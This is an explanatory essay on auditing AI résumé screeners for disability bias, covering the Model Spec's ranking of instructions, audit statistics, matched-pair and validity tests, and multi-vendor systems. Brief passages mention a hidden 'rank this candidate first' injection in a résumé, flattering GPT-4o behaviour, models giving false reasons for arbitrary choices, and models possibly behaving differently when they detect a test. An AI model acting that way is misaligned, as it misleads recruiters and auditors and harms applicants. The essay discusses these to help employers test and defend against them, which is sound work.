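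A usage policy binds the customer, while OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the model should behave, including when people want different things from it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The version of October 29, 2026 has five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, who here include rejected applicants.

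But caring about the applicant does not give them authority over the model. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the new text with the old and found this ranking essentially unchanged. In full, the ranking in an earlier version from October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), starts with "root" rules, which nobody can override, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and then defaults that context can override. Quoted text and documents have no authority.

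In a résumé screener, the vendor or the insurer is the developer, the recruiter is the user, and Dempsey's résumé is a document. If she hid the words "rank this candidate first" in it, the model should ignore them. But the model also has no duty to act on a line such as "I use a screen reader, so please send the test in an accessible format". The developer can change that, for example by instructing the model to forward every accommodation request it finds in a résumé, because the October 2025 version lets a higher-ranking instruction give authority to content that would otherwise have none.

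When Dempsey types into the vendor's chatbot, she becomes a user, but the developer's instructions still take priority over hers. If the developer has told the chatbot to discuss only technical faults, it may not help with her request for more time.

Her main protection therefore comes from the root rules, which rank highest and cover violations of law. Mowshowitz says the new version puts more emphasis on applicable laws and on the exposure of private information. The model should refuse an instruction to reject everyone who mentions a disability, which is plainly illegal, but rejecting everyone with a gap may or may not be. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's general position as letting the model warn people about a bad decision without substituting its own judgement, so a model that follows the Spec might well warn the recruiter and then apply the gap filter. The sample rule above goes further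 by holding the filter until a reviewer approves it.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* makes a serious argument for ranking instructions this way. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. Few employers or applicants would want a software company to decide whom everyone hires. A second argument, in the October 2025 version, is much less convincing for hiring. OpenAI expects developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users to lose out in an open market, but applicants do not choose the insurer's screening software, and the insurer loses no customers when it rejects them.

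A model may also fail to follow its own specification. *SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do, citing an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. The insurer should therefore write its hiring rules into its own instructions to the model and enforce the most important ones in ordinary code. For example, the code can block the model from sending rejection emails, so that a badly worded prompt cannot make it send one.

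## Testing whether the system follows the rules

An employer that has written rules for its screening system still has to check whether the software follows them. The usual method is a bias audit, which compares how often applicants from different groups get through. This can work for race and sex, where each group may have hundreds of applicants. It reveals much less about disability, so an employer also needs tests in which it controls the software's input.

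### Why a standard bias audit misses disability

New York City's required audit is the best-documented example. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. An auditor may also include disability, but Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months and found that nearly all covered only the required categories.

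Suppose the insurer adds disability to its own audit. Of 2,000 applicants, 60 say on a voluntary form that they are disabled. The software selects nine of the 60 (15%) and 388 of the other 1,940 (20%). The impact ratio is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths mark. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the insurer calculates its standard error, a measure of how much such a difference typically varies by luck:

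standard error = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 60 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,940) ≈ 0.047

The difference of 0.05 is only about 1.1 standard errors, and statisticians usually look for about two. A common alternative formula, which assumes that both groups share one underlying rate, gives just under one. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of applicants who disclosed a disability, 60 in total. If the software had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.83 and the system would have passed. The figures are compatible with a true selection rate for disabled applicants anywhere from about 8% to 26%, so they can neither establish discrimination nor rule it out. At the same rates, the insurer would need about 200 disclosures, from nearly 7,000 applicants, before the difference reached two standard errors.

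Applicants who leave the question blank add more uncertainty. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing answers about race and sex could move the published ratios. They assumed that everyone with a missing answer belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either all of them or none. Under those extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.80. If 400 of the insurer's applicants left the disability question blank, the same method would put the selection rate for disabled applicants between 2% (9 ÷ 460) and 89% (409 ÷ 460), a range too wide to be useful.

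Combining all disabilities in one group can also hide a penalty against one of them, but dividing 60 people by condition might leave only ten in each group. New York lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, or fewer than 40 people in this example. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) objects that the omitted groups are often the most vulnerable to bias.

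Another weakness of the city's measure for software that scores applicants is that it compares how often each group scores above the median, while an employer may interview only the top tenth. If half the disabled applicants scored above the median but none reached the top tenth, the audit could report a ratio of 1 while the employer interviewed no disabled people.

Auditors who lack enough real data may use test data instead, and the city sets no standards for it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such scores provide no information about the hiring software. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of frequently asked questions, says that the law requires no specific action based on an audit's results, although other discrimination laws still apply.

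### What matched pairs can prove

In a matched-pair audit, the tester writes the disability into the application, so no real applicant has to disclose one. The insurer could take 1,000 résumés and make two versions of each. In one, the applicant teaches spreadsheets at a low-vision association, and in the other at an adult-education charity. It then adds each version in turn to the same pool of other applications and records whether the software selects it.

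| | Disability version selected | Disability version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral version selected | 120 | 80 |
| Neutral version rejected | 40 | 760 |

The software treated both versions alike in 880 pairs. McNemar's test, the standard test for such data, uses only the 120 pairs in which the outcome changed. If mentioning the low-vision association made no difference, about half of these changes should go each way. In fact 80 went against the disability version and 40 in its favour:

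McNemar statistic = (80 − 40)² ÷ (80 + 40) = 1,600 ÷ 120 ≈ 13.3

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about once in 20 tests and reach 13.3 about once in 4,000. A slightly more cautious version, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, gives 12.7 instead of 13.3.

The software selected 20% of the neutral versions and 16% of the disability versions, so the impact ratio is exactly 0.80, which passes the four-fifths rule. The earlier example failed the rule, but its evidence was too weak to show anything. An employer needs to know both how large a difference is and whether chance could explain it. The four-fifths rule addresses only the first question and McNemar's test only the second, but reporting the difference with a margin of error covers both. In this example, the selection rate for the disability versions is 4 percentage points lower, with a margin of error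 of 2.1 points.

Because nothing else differs within a pair, the insurer can conclude that the changed words caused the lower selection rate. That conclusion applies only to this version of the software, with these résumés, jobs and settings. The test does not measure how many real applicants mention a disability, how the software treats other conditions, or whether a recruiter would correct the result. It also does not show that Carol Dempsey lost an interview this way, since the software rejected only the disability version in 80 of the 1,000 pairs. To show that, she would need the records of her own application.

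Some outcomes may change because the software gives inconsistent answers. The insurer can measure this by submitting pairs of identical applications. If 90 in 1,000 of these pairs also got different results, most of the 120 changes might be noise. But random changes should go both ways about equally, so noise would not explain the split of 80 to 40.

Without such a baseline, an auditor can easily misread a rate of change. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) ran audits on US census data, each recommending one of several methods for reducing bias. Hiding some people's race and sex changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete data changed it in 53.8%.

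The pairs must also be reasonably independent. A thousand pairs made from 50 people's résumés provide much less evidence than a thousand pairs each made from a different person's résumé. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* built 24,024 pairs, four separate ones for each of 6,006 real job advertisements. Results for pairs that share an advertisement may still be correlated, so a careful analysis would account for that.

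It also matters which applicants the software compares. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated audit in which language models write résumés and add signals of sex, age, disability and other traits. In the paper's example, there are 100 invented candidates for each of five jobs, and each candidate has one neutral résumé and nine altered versions. Six of the seven researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

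Yashwant and colleagues rank each version of a résumé only against other candidates' résumés with the same alteration. If mentioning a disability lowered every score by the same amount, the ranking would not change, and every rank-based measure would be perfect. Their separate measure of score changes would show the penalty, but an employer that looked only at shortlists would miss it. Changing one résumé at a time and leaving the rest of the pool unchanged, as in the insurer's test, avoids this problem.

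None of the nine altered versions isolates disability either. The closest one also adds fluency in English to a French-speaking candidate's résumé, so a bonus for the language could cancel a penalty for the disability.

### A layered test suite

Paired résumés test only the scoring. The insurer needs other kinds of tests for the rules that apply when an applicant asks for more time or sends a file the parser cannot read. The pass marks in this table are proposals, not legal standards.

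| Layer | Sample case | Measure | Pass mark | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired résumés | Volunteering at a low-vision association or an adult-education charity | Selections lost, over 4,000 pairs | Less than 2 points, including the margin of error | Half the loss the four-fifths rule allows when 20% are selected |
| Employment gaps | Gaps of 0, 3, 6, 7, 14 and 24 months, unexplained or due to treatment, caregiving or study | Change in score, with total experience held equal | No more than between two runs of the same résumé | The insurer's rules allow no penalty for the gap itself |
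| Formats | The same résumé in one column, in two columns and as a scan | Dates extracted correctly | All, or the applicant gets a chance to correct them | An applicant can fix only the errors she sees |
| Accommodation requests | 300 requests and 300 ordinary technical complaints | Requests recognised, and test clocks actually stopped | All 300 requests; no more than 60 complaints forwarded by mistake | A missed request can cost someone the job, while a false alarm costs a few minutes |
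| Opt-outs | Requests before, during and after a test | Scoring stopped, date of decision, what the recruiter sees | Same deadline as everyone else and no visible label | The insurer promises equal treatment |
| Accessibility trials | Eight testers for each assistive technology | Applications completed | All, by the standard route or a working alternative | A good average does not help the person who is locked out |
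| End-to-end timing | A request on the third day of a ten-day test period | Time to a stopped clock, a reply and a usable test | At once, one working day and four working days | Leaves time to take the test before it closes |
| Updates | The whole suite after a change to the model, prompt, parser or cutoff | Results compared with the previous version | Every mark above | A change to one part can affect the others |

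The pass mark determines how many résumé pairs the test needs. If 12% of pairs change outcome, the margin of error alone is 2.1 points with 1,000 pairs, so a fair system would fail more often than not. With 4,000 pairs, the margin is about 1.1 points, and a fair system would pass about 19 times in 20. A pass mark of "no statistically significant difference" would be a mistake, because an employer could pass by testing too few pairs to detect a difference.

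The résumés should include some from unqualified people, as those of Yashwant and colleagues do. Software that adds points for every mention of disability could wrongly select unqualified candidates, and a test that checks only whether candidates stop being selected when their résumés mention a disability would not detect this error.

Yashwant and colleagues also show how much the choice of measure matters. They pass a system if no more than 5% of candidates move into or out of the shortlist. Suppose the shortlist has ten places for 100 candidates, and two of the ten are replaced. Two candidates leave and two enter, so the outcome changes for 4% of candidates, and the system passes even though a fifth of the shortlist is new.

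The gap tests include both six and seven months because an average over all lengths could hide a cutoff at six. They also vary the reason for the gap. If a gap for medical treatment scores lower than an equally long gap for study, the software is penalising the illness as well as the absence. If an unexplained gap scores lower than an explained one, applicants are under pressure to reveal why they stopped working.

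In the format tests, the insurer should compare scores as well as dates, because the models Chen and Xiao tested often gave different results when only the format changed. A parser can extract every date correctly and still lose a job title or a list of skills.

Disabled people should write the accommodation requests used in testing, because engineers tend to write messages like the ones their software already handles. Some requests should be indirect, such as Dempsey's message about the timer. Testers also need to check the system's log to confirm that the clock stopped. They should then compare the data the scoring program receives before and after the request, to confirm that nothing about the disability was passed on.

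Even when a test finds no failures in n independent attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Recognising all 300 requests therefore suggests that the chatbot misses fewer than 1% of similar messages. If all 300 were in English, the result does not show how the chatbot would handle messages in Spanish.

For opt-outs, the insurer could submit pairs of equally strong invented applicants, one of whom opts out. It would have to use far fewer of these than résumé pairs because each one takes a recruiter's time. A few dozen would be too few to measure a small difference in selection, but enough to show whether opt-out applications go unopened until the interview places are gone.

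The accessibility trials need real people using their own equipment. An automatic checker can find a button without a label, but it may not detect that a time limit is too short for someone using a screen reader. If a barrier affects one in four users of a technology, the chance that at least one of eight testers who use it will meet the barrier is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%, compared with 58% for three testers. The insurer should pay the testers and have them complete every step, including asking for a change.

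Timing a request from end to end reveals delays that no single team would notice. Suppose the vendor's help desk, the insurer's coordinator and the vendor's technicians each take, in turn, the three working days they are allowed. Every team meets its target, but the applicant waits nine working days. If she asked for an accommodation on the third day of a ten-day test period, the period will close before she can start.

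The insurer should set all the thresholds before it sees any results. This prevents what Yashwant and colleagues call "threshold-shopping", which is adjusting the thresholds until the software passes. They also correct for the number of comparisons, because across the 90 in their example, a test with a false alarm rate of one in 20 would wrongly flag a completely fair system four or five times on average. An employer can repeat any failed comparison with fresh résumés before deciding that the software is at fault.

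### Whether the system picks the stronger candidate

An employer also has to test the validity of the scores, because a program that chose applicants at random would treat disabled and non-disabled people equally and could pass the paired résumé test. Making a system fairer by one measure can also make it less accurate for everyone. In Tomar's audits, one common method of equalising error rates between groups cut accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and in the worst-served group.

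Testing whether a screening system follows the rules is difficult because an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building pairs of résumés in which they already know which candidate is stronger. They collected 186 job descriptions and used language models to list each job's required and preferred qualifications. For each job, they generated a basic résumé that met exactly the requirements. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications to create a weaker candidate, and added the same number of preferred ones to create a stronger candidate.

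Given two candidates, a valid system should always choose the one who has all the other's qualifications and more. Castleman and colleagues call the share of correct choices criterion validity. They also made pairs of candidates with the same qualifications in different words, and added a name, award or membership that suggested a race and gender. These two candidates don't differ in any way relevant to the job, so the system should abstain. The share of correct abstentions is called discriminant validity.

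The table gives results for software engineering jobs from five of the nine models.

| Model | Chose the stronger candidate | Abstained between equal candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 74% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 72% | 96% |

Gemma nearly always found the stronger candidate but usually picked a winner even when neither was stronger. The larger Llama model was better at abstaining in those cases but worse at finding the stronger candidate. Both measures are needed, because a system that always abstained would score 100% on abstaining correctly and zero on finding the stronger candidate.

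Most of the nine models failed to abstain in more than 10% of equal pairs. Abstention also varied by job. GPT-5's rate was 98% for software engineers and 84% for nurse practitioners. Some models acknowledged that the candidates were equally qualified and then justified a choice with a false reason, such as better formatting. A recruiter reading that explanation would not know that the choice was arbitrary.

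The models also had trouble with small differences. When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés. For most models, the great majority of errors on unequal pairs were abstentions, not choices of the weaker candidate. Castleman and colleagues consider abstention the safer error in hiring, but that depends on what the employer does next. The stronger candidate still has a chance if a recruiter reads both applications, but she may lose her place if the software treats a missing answer as a low score.

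These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. An employer can rerun the method with current models and its own job descriptions, which also reduces the risk that a model saw the test during training. The results may somewhat overstate how well the models perform, because criterion validity fell by an average of nine percentage points on real résumés from Reddit. The method covers only cases in which one candidate is clearly more qualified, so it provides no correct answer for a choice between someone with deeper database experience and someone who explains forecasts better.

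Castleman and colleagues tested race and gender, but the insurer could adapt the equal pairs to disability. It would have to keep evidence of skill the same in both versions, because if only Dempsey's version mentioned teaching spreadsheets, choosing her would be reasonable. The insurer also needs the scripted requests, because disability is irrelevant to the score but not to accommodation. A system that ignored a request for an accessible test would do well on discriminant validity and still break the rules.

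Many employers need a ranked list, so they do not let their software abstain. They can instead check that each version in an equal pair wins about half the time. A balanced result does not make the individual choices less arbitrary, so the list should show ties. The employer could then draw lots or have a recruiter read both applications.

### Testing a system with several suppliers

An employer may have to test parts of a screening system that different companies built and control. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), Sharma and Molamohammadi review research and regulation and argue that a résumé parser, a ranking program and an employer's cutoff can each seem fair alone but discriminate together.

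Suppose all three companies have accurate evidence that their own part of the system works. The parser's supplier shows that its product reads 98% of dates correctly, the ranking company shows that its model treats equal experience equally, and the insurer shows that the job really needs eight years' experience. The system can still wrongly reject Dempsey. If the parser misreads her gap and credits her with seven years instead of nine, the ranking program accepts the figure and the cutoff rejects her.

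Sharma and Molamohammadi describe how this makes errors harder to detect, trace and fix. Testing each part separately misses the error, each company sees only its own part when someone investigates, and the company legally required to fix the problem may not control the code. They also argue that no single company could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all the companies cooperated. They did not test any hiring systems, so their study cannot show how often these problems occur.

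That may be too pessimistic for an employer that can submit test applications. The insurer can discover that Dempsey's résumé fails without seeing inside the parser. It can then enter her correct dates by hand and run the ranking again. If she passes, the parser is the likely cause. Sharma and Molamohammadi themselves recommend testing the parts separately and together.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that creating test data requires at least the ability to query the system. This approach therefore depends on permission to submit test applications, which a vendor may refuse. Partial access can also mislead. *Access Denied* (2025) found that leaving one important feature out of the data can give auditors the wrong result. For example, if the real system uses completion times and the insurer's test applications contain none, the test will miss any penalty for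 slowness.

The insurer's contract could require the vendor to allow testing, give notice of updates and correct faults by a set deadline. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend new audits at least every quarter, and after vendor updates or changes to cutoffs. They also recommend recording which software version and settings applied to each decision, and reassessing past applicants when someone discovers bias. If the insurer fixed the parser but lacked those records, it might not know which applicants it had wrongly rejected.

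### Secrecy, sensitive data and recognisable tests

Employers and vendors may want to keep bias tests secret because a bad result can become evidence against them. Some have lawyers commission the tests so they can claim attorney-client privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. Privilege generally protects the legal advice but not the underlying facts, such as the scores the software produced. A company that cites its tests in its defence may have to disclose them. The May 2026 discovery order in the Workday case concerned bias tests.

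Secrecy can also keep results from the engineers who could fix the software. It would be sensible for engineers to run the ordinary test suite before every release and for lawyers to advise separately on what the results mean. The employer would then have to accept that a court might see a failed test, but it would be in a much better position if the records also showed that it fixed the problem promptly.

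One commenter in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* noted that disability is hard to estimate from limited information and that people may not want to share it. The city forbids auditors to infer missing demographic data. The same restriction makes sense for real applicants' disabilities, and it is consistent with the sample rules, which forbid guesses about unexplained gaps.

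An outside firm could instead survey applicants after the hiring decision and give the insurer only totals, leaving out any group of fewer than ten. This would protect applicants' privacy but hide the rarest conditions. The survey could still reveal a broad problem, and matched pairs could test how the system treats specific conditions without collecting anyone's medical information.

Finally, a language model may behave differently if it detects a test. Invented résumés can be easy to recognise when dozens of nearly identical ones arrive together, or when an award has a title as explicit as "Outstanding Blind Analyst". The models that wrote résumés for Yashwant and colleagues sometimes asked for confirmation that the request was for a legitimate bias audit. This is only weak evidence that a scoring model would detect a test, because the default prompt for writing the résumés mentioned bias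 testing, while a scoring model would normally see only the résumé and the job description.

The insurer can make its tests harder to recognise by sending them through the ordinary application form, spreading them over several weeks and mixing them with real applications. It can also ask another model to pick out the invented résumés. If that model does no better than guessing, the scoring model probably can't recognise them easily either. If it can tell them apart from real ones, the insurer should rewrite the most obvious ones and see whether the disability penalty changes.
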